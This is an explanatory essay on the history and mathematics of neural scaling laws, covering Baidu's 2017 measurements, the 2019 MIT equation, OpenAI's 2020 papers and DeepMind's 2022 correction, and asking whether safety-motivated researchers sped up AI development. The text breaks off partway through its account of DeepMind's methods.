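# Did Safety-Motivated Researchers Change the Course of AI by Finding Neural Scaling Laws?

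## What are neural scaling laws, and what does counterfactual impact mean here?

A neural scaling law is an empirical equation that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. The best-known examples date from January 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) set out such equations for language models, the type of AI system that writes text. The team did the work at OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, and several members worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Some observers think the work was decisive for the field's later development. Others think someone else would have done the same soon afterwards, with much the same result.

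### Training, loss and scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. To train the network, a computer gives it examples, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The computer repeats this many thousands of times. A language model trains on passages of text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

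A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts text, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. Researchers normally measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a large network can partly memorise its training text.

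To lower a model's loss, a developer can increase the model's size, the training data (counted in tokens) or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Size is measured in parameters, and the usual way of counting them, given in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), leaves out those that only translate tokens into numbers. Kaplan and colleagues found cleaner trends when they counted this way.

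The compute needed to train a model depends on its size and on how much data it processes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. That training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, or about ten years of computing at a million billion operations per second. A fixed amount of compute therefore forces a choice between a larger model that processes less text and a smaller model that processes more. The split that gives the lowest loss is called the compute-optimal allocation.

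### The power law

The equations in question are power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor:

loss = a × (scale)^(−b)

Here "scale" can mean parameters, tokens or operations, *a* is a constant, and the exponent *b* sets how fast the loss falls.

With a hypothetical exponent of 0.1, ten times the scale multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, so 79% of the loss remains. A hundred times the scale leaves 63%, and a thousand times leaves 50%. Each tenfold increase removes the same proportion of the remaining loss but costs ten times as much as the one before, so returns diminish, steeply when measured in money, but do not stop. The hypothetical exponent is close to those Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models, which lie between 0.05 and about 0.1.

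People have paid to scale up models, even though halving the loss takes a thousand times the scale, because a lower loss tends to go with a more useful model. Brown and colleagues found that improvements in loss brought consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. But Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that a smooth fall in loss may hide what look like sudden changes in ability, so predicting the loss well isn't enough to predict what a model will be able to do.

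### Why a straight line matters to whoever pays

Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives

log(loss) = log(a) − b × log(scale)

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On a chart where each step along both axes is a multiplication, a power law therefore appears as a straight line, and the exponent can be read from its slope.

Suppose that a laboratory trains three small models, at costs of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and measures losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.5. (These numbers are also invented, again with an exponent of 0.1.) The three points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. By extending the line, the laboratory can predict a loss of about 2.0 for a million-dollar model and 1.6 for a ten-million-dollar one before spending the money. Without the line, it would be risking ten million dollars on intuition. Runs of this size are also hard to repeat.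 When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, they judged it too expensive to train the model again.

Researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu saw this use early. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) studied learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, and suggested that predictable curves could help people decide whether to enlarge a data set or buy more computing power.

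But the straight line may not continue beyond the range tested. Hestness and colleagues sketched a learning curve that is straight in the middle and flat at each end. With very little data a model can only guess, and with enough data it should reach an error that nothing can remove, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues also expected their trends to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it in the range they tested. Later evidence from larger models is mixed. GPT-3 extended the trend with compute by a factor of a hundred, with only small deviations. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, then a clear departure by Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. Either Gopher had too little training for its size or the line bends.

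The word "law" can mislead, because a scaling law is a regularity in measurements, and a person who bets on one is betting that the regularity continues. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a workshop, reports one participant's remark that the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. They also admitted that they had no solid theory of why the equations hold, which makes it hard to know when to trust them.

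### Counterfactual impact

The counterfactual impact of a person or a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person or work. The term is common among people trying to work out how to do the most good. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the person's spine in doing so. The bystander saved a life, but the paramedics would have saved it without the spinal injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact was to cause that injury. The page adds that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work soon afterwards, so each person's counterfactual impact is smaller.

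Discoveries are a special case because someone else would usually have made them later. The researcher Carl Shulman gives the example of Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder behind the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution. Others would eventually have made Borlaug's discoveries, so Shulman would credit him with bringing the technologies about faster, not with making them possible. The impact to count is therefore the acceleration, or how much sooner an event happened because of the work. If a result is worth *v* per year and the work brought it forward by *t* years, the contribution is roughly *v* × *t*, regardless of the result's total value over all time.

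This can still be a great deal. In the same article, *high impact science*, Shulman notes that malaria killed over 781,000 people in 2009. If progress will one day bring deaths down to zero, making the whole process happen a year earlier would save 781,000 lives, and making it happen a day earlier would save 2,139.

How long a discovery would have been delayed without its discoverer varies enormously. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on a forum about technological progress, gives the example of oxygen, which Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. The discovery was hugely influential, but Scheele brought it forward by only about two years. As an example of a much longer delay, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* proposes Claude Shannon's theory of information, because the closest earlier work was some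 twenty years old and lacked the core ideas.

Readers of the post on oxygen raised two objections. One thought that in most contexts an idea's total influence matters more than what its discoverer added. That seems right if one is asking how important scaling laws are, but it does not help determine what difference certain people made by finding them. Another reader argued that the runner-up's effort is not wasted, because a group that was close to a discovery needs less time to understand and use it. If that is true of scaling laws, publishing them may have had its quickest effect on the groups that were already close to finding them.

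Acceleration can also be good or bad. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes discoveries as making information arrive earlier. Getting an answer early is worth a lot for questions about AI safety but hardly matters for many questions in mathematics. By the same reasoning, developing powerful AI sooner could do harm if it leaves less time to answer the safety questions.

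The formula *v* × *t* also assumes that without the discovery, the same events would have happened, only later. This may be wrong, for example because of a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows progress to jump once someone decides to use it. If nobody had tried very large training runs for several more years, chips would have kept improving, and the eventual advance might have been more abrupt. So a two-year delay in the discovery need not have delayed everything that follows from it by two years.

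### Four steps in "the discovery"

To speak of "the discovery of scaling laws" as one event invites confusion, because the credit and the likely delay may differ between its parts. It helps to separate four steps:

1. **Finding the power law**: observing that error falls as a power law when scale grows.
2. **Joining the quantities**: finding equations that relate model size, data and compute to one another, so that one can plan a training run.
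3. **Making the bet**: committing money, chips and staff to a very large training run because the equations predict a good result.
4. **Publishing**: giving the equations, and the results of the bet, to everyone else.

Baidu's researchers had already found a power law in data by 2017, so anyone at OpenAI can have added only so much to that step. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) names Baidu and OpenAI as the groups that most notably put numbers on the idea that bigger is better. The main contribution to joining the quantities came from two 2020 papers, one by Kaplan and colleagues and its sequel from OpenAI that October, by Tom Henighan and colleagues. Other researchers were also working on this. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) offers a way to predict error from model size and data together, and Kaplan and colleagues noted in a footnote that a paper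 with similar predictions had appeared after they finished their own work.

Few groups have the resources to make the bet, and they must also be willing to spend them on one model. Someone could be fairly easy to replace as a discoverer of the equations but much harder to replace as the person who persuades a company to act on them, or the other way round. Publishing is a separate step, since OpenAI could have made the bet and kept the equations to itself. The steps may also differ in whether they were good for safety. Equations that help people foresee what AI will be able to do could be worth having even if the race to build it was not.

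### Dates

- **December 2017**: Hestness and colleagues at Baidu report power laws in translation, language, images and speech.
- **2018 to 2019**: The largest language models grow from 100 million to 11 billion parameters.
- **September 2019**: *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* appears.
- **January 2020**: Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models.
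- **Early 2020**: Microsoft's Turing-NLG reaches 17 billion parameters.
- **May 2020**: Brown and colleagues at OpenAI present GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- **October 2020**: Henighan and colleagues extend the equations to images, video and other data.
- **December 2021**: DeepMind describes Gopher, with 280 billion parameters.
- **March 2022**: DeepMind's Chinchilla study revises the compute-optimal allocation in favour of more data.
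- **November 2022**: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

### The two questions at issue

The order of events fits more than one causal explanation. Perhaps the equations of January 2020 led to GPT-3 and so to ChatGPT, or perhaps models were already growing so quickly that the equations only described a course the field had taken. The dispute is about safety-motivated researchers, meaning people whose stated reasons for working on AI included reducing the risk of severe harm from advanced systems. Did their work on scaling laws change the course of the field, so that large-scale training came sooner or in a different form than it would have without them? If so, was that good for safety?

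## What was known about scaling before 2020?

How much credit the OpenAI team deserves depends partly on what other people already knew. By the end of 2019, published papers had shown that error falls as a power law as data grows, that this holds for text, speech and images, and that one equation can relate error to both data and model size. None of those papers included a measured law for training compute, and their largest models were much smaller than the ones OpenAI was about to study.

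### Theory from the early 1990s

Theorists expected a learning machine's error to fall as a power law in the number of training examples long before anyone trained large networks. Hestness and colleagues surveyed this work in their 2017 paper from Baidu. In 1992 and 1993, Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive power laws with exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on what they assumed about the problem. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby, among others, found similar behaviour in simple neural networks. Other theorists proved upper limits on the error, most of which also had exponents of 0.5 or 1.

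Suppose someone estimates how often a coin lands heads by flipping it many times and taking the proportion of heads. The typical gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, which is an exponent of 0.5, so halving the gap takes four times as many flips. With an exponent of 1, it would take only twice as many. Hestness and colleagues prove a version of the square-root result in an appendix.

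At these rates, ten times the data would remove 68% of the error with an exponent of 0.5, and 90% with an exponent of 1. But most of the exponents that Baidu measured lie between 0.07 and 0.35, so the theory was right about the shape of the curve but greatly overestimated its slope.

One likely reason is that the proofs need assumptions that real applications break, for example that at least one of the available models fits the data correctly, or that there are far more examples than the model could memorise. Kaplan and colleagues mention another possibility, which they offer only as a very rough interpretation. In some older statistical methods, the exponent is roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data, so a task with many relevant features would have a small exponent. In practice, anyone who wanted to know how much a larger data set would help had to measure it.

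### Scattered measurements, 2001 to 2018

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained several simple language systems on samples from a collection of a billion words, to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at Baidu thought that the error in these results appeared to follow a power law. They also estimated that, to make use of more text, two of Banko and Brill's models had to grow in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power of about 0.72. For Baidu's neural language models, the exponent was 0.69.

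Baidu's speech researchers had also seen the pattern before the 2017 study. Their 2016 paper, *Deep Speech 2*, describes a system that transcribes English or Mandarin speech. When they trained a 68-million-parameter model on different amounts of speech, the proportion of words it got wrong fell as a power law with the amount of data. The paper lists Dario Amodei first, who later co-wrote with Kaplan at OpenAI and now runs the AI company Anthropic. But the author list starts in alphabetical order, so his position does not show that he led the work.

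In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues reported that accuracy in image recognition "increases logarithmically" with the volume of training data. Hestness and colleagues found this conclusion curious, since their own image results followed a power law. The two patterns are easy to confuse over a short range. Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy, whereas under a power law it removes the same share of the remaining error. Suppose ten times the data cuts the error from 50% to 40%. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30% under the logarithmic rule and 32% under the power law, and imperfect tuning could easily hide that difference. After five tenfold increases, the logarithmic rule would leave no errors, while the power law would leave about 16%. Two groups with similar results could therefore draw very different conclusions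 about the value of adding more data.

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* lists other power laws in data size, found in work on medical images in 2015, translation in 2017 and language processing in 2018. The 2018 paper, by Mark Johnson and colleagues, was about using a small pilot data set to predict accuracy with a large one. Each group worked on one kind of problem, and none had established that the pattern was general.

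### What the Baidu team measured

The Baidu team tested this in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they chose types of model that had recently given the best results, shuffled a large training set, and split it into shards, each roughly twice as large as the one before. The smallest shard might hold 0.1% of the data and the next 0.2%, with the full set of shards covering a hundredfold to thousandfold range in size. They tested the models trained on each shard on the same held-out examples.

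The team looked for the best model at each amount of data, because training one fixed model on every shard would have given a misleading curve. A small network stops improving once it has learned as much as it can hold. In the speech experiments, a model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. For each shard, the team trained many candidates of different sizes, often with different training settings as well, and kept the one that did best on the held-out examples. They used its size to choose the candidates for the next shard. The results of the best models formed the learning curve. Because of this search, the study used as much computing as one graphics chip could do in roughly 50 years.

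The measured exponent depends heavily on whether model size is held fixed. In translation, two models of fixed size improved with more data at exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 until they approached their limits. The curve made from the best model at each data size was much flatter, with an exponent of 0.128, but continued over a wider range of data. A laboratory that intends to enlarge its model along with its data should plan with the flatter curve.

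The table below lists the main exponents. The last column is 2^(1/*b*), where *b* is the exponent, and leaves out the irreducible error, which no amount of data can remove.

| Task | What the error measures | Exponent | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
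| Language model, by character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language model, by word | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

Halving the error in speech recognition therefore takes about ten times the data, which a large company could hope to collect. Halving the loss of a word model would take about 39,000 times the data, and may be impossible with any amount, because some of the loss comes from the unpredictability of language itself. The rows are not strictly comparable, since halving a loss is not the same as halving the number of mistakes. But the differences between them are enormous, and more data helped least in language.

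### Better designs lowered the curve but did not tilt it

The team compared three designs for word models. Two were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time, with two and four layers. The third was a recurrent highway network, which has a quite different internal structure. The four-layer LSTM did about 1.5% worse than the two-layer one, but as the data grew, all three improved at almost exactly the same rate. In the character models, changing the method that adjusts the parameters during training lowered the whole curve by about 5% but hardly changed its slope. Two very different speech systems had nearly equal exponents, 0.299 and 0.296.

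Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs shift the curve downwards without changing the exponent. This seems to favour scaling over better designs, because a better design helps once while more data keeps helping, but a single improvement can matter a lot when the exponent is small. At the exponent for character models, lowering the loss by 5% is equivalent to adding about 70% more data. The team also compared only designs that existed at the time, mostly recurrent networks for language, so their results don't rule out a design that would change the exponent.

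There is also some risk of circularity, because researchers who keep tuning until their points return to a line will tend to find a line. The team's word models began to drift above the line when trained on 10% of the text collection, and their character models at 2%. The team took this as a sign of bad settings, tuned the larger models more carefully, and closed much of the gap. But further tuning could also have pushed the loss below the line, and the word models settled at or just above it. The fit is probably real, though the largest models are weaker evidence for it than the smaller ones.

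### Predicting the need for compute

The Baidu team also wrote that their curves might give people "a way to project the compute requirements to reach a particular accuracy level". They advised chip designers that if error falls predictably with scale, each faster generation of chips should bring a predictable gain in accuracy. A technique that loses some accuracy in exchange for speed may also be worthwhile, because the developer can use the speed to train a larger model on more data.

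Hestness and colleagues published nearly everything needed for a law relating loss to compute. They measured both how loss falls with more data and how the size of the best model grows with the data. For the two-layer word models, the second exponent was 0.69, so with ten times the data the best model is about five times as large. If training compute is proportional to model size times data, as it is when the number of passes through the data stays the same, then ten times the data needs about 49 times the compute and lowers the loss by about 14%. This gives an exponent for compute of roughly 0.04, close to the 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for a different kind of network. Hestness and colleagues did not combine their two exponents in this way.

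Extrapolating from the 2017 results would not necessarily have encouraged anyone. Halving the loss of a word model would have required a model about 1,500 times larger and nearly 60 million times the compute. The team wrote that the possible gains in language modelling would be immense if someone found a way to improve the exponent. They suggested looking at how researchers select and enrich the data, for example by filtering it, so that the model would learn more from each additional example. The paper can be read as evidence that language models needed a new idea more than a bigger budget.

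### What Baidu lacked

The most important missing piece was probably the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, the same year as the Baidu study. Big Technology's profile *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) says it allowed faster training and much larger models than earlier methods. An LSTM has to finish with one token before it starts on the next, which limits how much extra chips can help. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, so the work is much easier to spread over many chips. Baidu's law for language was measured on a design that people were about to abandon, and its paper could not show whether the same slope would hold for the Transformer.

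Baidu's experiments were also smaller than those of Kaplan and colleagues. Baidu's largest speech models had 193 million parameters, and its word models trained on at most 40% of a billion-word collection. Kaplan and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion parameters and had about forty times as much text. Baidu's longest runs took six weeks, and the team ran out of GPU memory on the largest data sets in every field. The workarounds they knew of would have required substantial changes to their software.

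The Baidu team also stopped after measuring the curves. It did not train a model far beyond the measured range to see whether the prediction held, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. According to Big Technology, the laboratory fell apart after disputes inside the company over control of its technology, and this may have been as much a reason for stopping as the science was.

### How the paper went down in 2018

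The clearest trace from that year is a conference talk, Hestness (2018), *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, given in September at an AI conference that the publisher O'Reilly and Intel held in San Francisco. The organisers listed it under platforms and infrastructure, and under text, language and speech. They advertised that attendees would learn about Baidu's new model designs for recognising speech, generating speech and processing language. According to O'Reilly's speaker page, *Joel Hestness* (2018), he was a systems researcher who studied how to spread training over large clusters of machines and had previously worked on the design of graphics chips.

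The talk suggests that the paper reached engineers who build computing systems and was presented to them as practical advice about handling scale. They were a natural audience, since the paper has a section on hardware design. A talk is weak evidence of what readers thought, and most papers get no more attention than this one did. But nothing in the talk suggests that a company should spend millions of dollars on one language model on the basis of a scaling curve.

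### One equation for data and model size

In September 2019 Jonathan Rosenfeld and Nir Shavit of MIT, with two colleagues, published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They thought Baidu's results were strikingly consistent but hard to use in practice. The Baidu team had to search over many models at large scale to draw their curve, which few others could afford, and the curve did not predict how a particular model would perform.

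The four researchers avoided the search by fixing in advance a rule for enlarging the model, usually by making every layer wider, and leaving all other settings alone. They then trained a grid of models of different sizes on different amounts of data. The core of the equation they fitted is

error ≈ *a* × (data)^(−*α*) + *b* × (model size)^(−*β*) + *c*

The first term is the error from having too little data, the second is the error from having too small a model, and *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Enlarging the model barely helps if the data term is much larger than the model term, and adding data barely helps if the model term is much larger. They added another factor to describe models that can only guess because the model or its data set is very small, and said they had chosen the factor's form for convenience.

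They tested the equation on six image datasets and three text datasets. Each had 42 to 49 combinations of model size and amount of data, and the equation had at most six adjustable constants, so a good fit was not guaranteed. To test prediction, they fitted the equation using only models up to a sixteenth of full size and data up to an eighth of the full amount, then predicted the error of every larger combination. The average relative error of these predictions was 4.5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled pictures, and 0.5% on a hundred million words of Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia model was a variety of Transformer, but its largest version had only 41 million parameters.

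In the discussion at the end they also considered how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Since training compute is proportional to model size times data, they looked for the combination with the smallest product that reaches a given error. The answer is to choose the two so that

*α* × (data term) = *β* × (model term)

If the two exponents are equal, compute is used most efficiently when limited data and limited model size contribute equally to the error. If the model exponent is larger, the model term should be the smaller of the two, because enlarging the model reduces error faster than adding data. They published this formula for compute-optimal allocation four months before the OpenAI paper, but they gave it only one paragraph and did not run experiments to check it. Their method also kept the training settings constant at every size. They considered this a serious restriction and left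 the question of how the best settings change with scale to future work.

### How the 2020 paper treats its predecessors

In their related work section, Kaplan and colleagues credit early studies, including Banko and Brill's, with finding power laws between performance and the amount of data. They describe the Baidu paper and a 2019 follow-up by some of the same people as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature". They also cite a 2019 paper by Aran Komatsuzaki that has parallels with their findings on allocating compute, and note that a family of image models from Google seems to follow a power law between accuracy and model size.

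Kaplan and colleagues disagree with Baidu about how much data a larger model needs. Baidu's exponent of 0.69 implies that a word-level language model eight times larger is best suited to about twenty times the data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it needs only about five times the data to avoid a penalty from overfitting, which is the tendency of a large model to memorise its examples. The two teams asked slightly different questions, since Baidu looked for the best model for a given amount of data, and OpenAI looked for the amount of data at which overfitting stops hurting a given model. But the difference affects whether someone planning a large training run should spend more on a larger model or on more text.

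Kaplan and colleagues noted that they had finished their work before *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* appeared. If so, they had their main results by about September 2019, and two groups reached a joint equation for data and model size at nearly the same time. No outside source confirms that date, but it is plausible because the range of experiments in the OpenAI paper would have taken many months.

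These credits come near the end of the paper, and the introduction does not mention Baidu. That may be one reason so many people later thought OpenAI's team had discovered scaling laws.

### The dispute over credit

Years later, a small public argument arose online over whether Baidu had laid the groundwork for scaling laws before OpenAI. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* is a garbled copy of a news article about that argument. Its main evidence is a November 2024 podcast interview in which Amodei recalled working on speech recognition at Baidu in late 2014 and noticing that the models improved when the team gave them more data, made them larger and trained them for longer. This agrees with what Amodei told Big Technology. He joined Baidu in November 2014, and he said that the "very smooth trends" in the speech work made a big impression on him. Newcomer's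 *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* also reports that he told a conference he was "among the first to document the scaling laws".

Greg Diamos, a co-author of the 2017 paper, gives a fuller account in the Nutanix podcast *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024). The first hint came from Jesse Engel, a materials scientist on the speech team, who varied all the system's settings and plotted the results. One plot seemed to show a simple relation between accuracy, the amount of data and the size of the model. Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers and chose this as their subject. They spent about a year trying to reproduce the effect in other fields and to find a case where it failed. In his words, "we absolutely could not break it". He adds that Amodei in particular understood what it implied and took the idea with him into GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

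Diamos misremembers some details. He places the paper in 2016, but it came out in December 2017. He also recalls a theoretical explanation for the effect, but he and his co-authors wrote at the time that existing theory did not explain their exponents. Both men have reasons to remember their own part as important. Still, their accounts agree on the main point, and *Deep Speech 2* supports them, having reported a power law in 2016. It seems well established that Amodei saw the trend at Baidu, but the claim that this led to GPT-2 rests, in this account, on Diamos's word about a company where he did not work.

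Amodei left Baidu before the 2017 study and did not co-author it. He spent ten months at Google and joined OpenAI in 2016. So he took the early observation about speech with him, but he would have learned of the results in the other three fields as any other reader would. At OpenAI, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the 2020 research, and the paper lists Amodei's contribution as guidance throughout the project.

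Part of the argument is about which country deserves the credit. The claim that "China discovered it first" is accurate about the funding but misleading about the researchers. Baidu, a Chinese company, paid for the work and gave the AI researcher Andrew Ng a $100 million budget to build a team. But the laboratory was in Silicon Valley. Amodei came from Stanford, and Diamos came from the American chip company Nvidia, where he had helped design the processors, according to AIwire's *Baidu Researcher* (2016).

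Which laboratory was first depends on what counts as the discovery. Power laws in data predate the work of both Baidu and OpenAI. Baidu's team was the first to show them across several fields with the same method, and claimed only that. MIT researchers published the first joint equation for data and model size. OpenAI's claim to be first has to rest on compute, Transformers and scale.

The Baidu connection also weakens the overlap as evidence that scaling laws were bound to appear. When two groups find the same thing without contact, it is good evidence that a third would have found it soon, but Baidu and OpenAI were not independent, because Amodei worked at both. The MIT group is better evidence, since its members started from Baidu's published paper and reached a joint equation within two years, using far smaller models.

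## What did the 2020 papers add, and what held up?

OpenAI's two 2020 papers added a law for training compute and a rule for dividing that compute between model size and training text. They tested both on Transformers over a much wider range of sizes than earlier work had. The law has held up with one amendment, but the rule failed. In 2022 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that the rule put too much compute into larger models and too little into more text.

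### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their training text, WebText2, consisted of web pages linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from readers. It contained about 23 billion tokens, and the team also trained on subsets as small as 22 million. A standard run had 250,000 steps, each of which updated the parameters once using a batch of about half a million tokens, so it went through the whole collection nearly six times.

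A developer can use parameters to add depth (more layers of processing) or width (more numbers to represent each token), but the choice mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with a similar number of parameters, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The exceptions were models with a single layer and models of extreme proportions. The rest of the paper depends on this finding, which let the team describe a Transformer by its size alone.

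The type of network did matter. LSTMs, the older design that Baidu had used, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did. They fell behind on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to draw on.

### Three laws and a joint equation

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that loss falls as a power law with parameters when text is plentiful, with text when the model is large, and with compute when the developer picks the best model size for each amount of compute.

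| What grows | Exponent | Loss left after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% | 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 80% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 89% | 1 million times |

Compute has the smallest exponent because it has to be split between a larger model and more text. The straight lines held over about six factors of ten in parameters, eight in compute and a little over two in data. When the team tested the same models on books and Wikipedia, the loss fell with parameters at nearly the same rate.

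The joint equation for parameters (*N*) and data (*D*) is

loss = [ (*N*c / *N*)^0.74 + *D*c / *D* ]^0.103

where *N*c and *D*c are constants. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the law for parameters remains, since 0.74 × 0.103 is 0.076. With an unlimited model the first term vanishes and a law for data remains.

The team chose this equation partly because of how they expected overfitting to shrink as data grows, an argument they called speculative. The fit was excellent except on the smallest data set. Unlike the MIT researchers' 2019 equation, the team's equation has no floor and raises the whole sum to a power.

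### The rule for spending compute

On a fixed budget, a model twice as large can process only half as much text. To find the best compromise, Kaplan and colleagues fitted another equation, this time for models that stop training after *S* steps:

loss = (*N*c / *N*)^0.077 + (*S*c / *S*)^0.76

The first term is the loss that a model of this size would reach if trained indefinitely. The second is the extra loss from stopping early. Enlarging the model lowers the first term and, since the budget is fixed, raises the second. The total is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first, because 0.077 / 0.76 is about 0.1. This ratio is the same at every budget, so the best run stops about 10% above the loss the model could eventually reach.

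The rule for model size follows in three steps:

1. Along the best runs, loss is always about 1.1 times the first term, so it falls as *N*^(−0.076).
2. The same loss falls with compute as *C*^(−0.054), an exponent that the team calculated from its laws for model size, training steps and batch size.
3. If both describe the same loss, *N*^0.076 must grow in proportion to *C*^0.054. Model size therefore grows as *C* to the power 0.054 / 0.076, or 0.71.

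Direct measurement gave 0.73. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, data grows as compute to the power of the remaining 0.27.

With ten times the compute, one should therefore train a model about five times larger on only about twice the text. Nearly all the additional text could go into larger batches, which many chips can process side by side, so training would take hardly any more steps. The team estimated that a run planned by their rule would reach the same loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice at the time, which was to train a model until it had almost stopped improving. They concluded that "Big models may be more important than big data."

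### Limits that the team stated

At large enough scale, the spending rule contradicts the joint equation. Data should grow as compute to the 0.54 to keep overfitting small, but under the rule it grows only as compute to the 0.27. At some amount of compute, the compute law will therefore predict a lower loss than so little data could produce. The team put this point at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 9 × 10²³ operations, and warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They wrote that the point was still many orders of magnitude away. Four months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, whose training compute was within a factor of ten of their estimate.

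Some of the team's other caveats look prescient now. They said they might not have tuned a setting that affects scaling. They had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments at each step) for short runs, which might have helped, and they did not trust their formula for the best batch size far outside the range they had tested.

### Images, video and mathematics

That October Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, applied the method to images, video, pictures paired with text, and mathematical problems. In all four areas, Transformers improved smoothly with size and compute. The equation now had a floor:

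loss = *a* × (scale)^(−*b*) + *c*

Here *c* is the floor. In mathematics, the team also found scaling laws for problems outside the range the model had trained on.

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reported that when image-generating models were trained further to classify photographs, their accuracy kept improving with size even as the loss on generating pictures levelled off. So when a model's loss is near its floor, a small further fall may come with a substantial gain on another task.

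The paper strengthened the case that the pattern was not limited to language. It gave weaker support to the rule for allocating compute. Its allocation exponents roughly agree with 0.73, but it shares two of the faults that produced that figure, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024).

### What was new

Against the work of Baidu and MIT, the 2020 papers made four additions:

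- **A measured law for compute.** Baidu's exponents had only implied one.
- **A measured rule for spending compute.** The MIT team had only an untested formula.
- **Range.** OpenAI's compute trend covered a range of a hundred million, far wider than any of Baidu's curves, on the design that language models would go on using.
- **The weak effect of shape.** Changes in a Transformer's proportions hardly moved the curve, whereas Baidu's better designs had at least lowered it.

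The law for compute and the wide range of scales probably did the most to make the results persuasive, because a laboratory could use them to predict what a larger budget would achieve. The rule for allocating compute was the most original scientific contribution, because nobody had measured one before.

### DeepMind's correction

In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported on more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

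- They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Model size grew as compute to the 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, tried many model sizes at each, and located the bottom of the resulting valley by fitting a parabola. This gave 0.49.
- They fitted an equation to all the final losses, *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β, and solved for its minimum. This gave 0.46.

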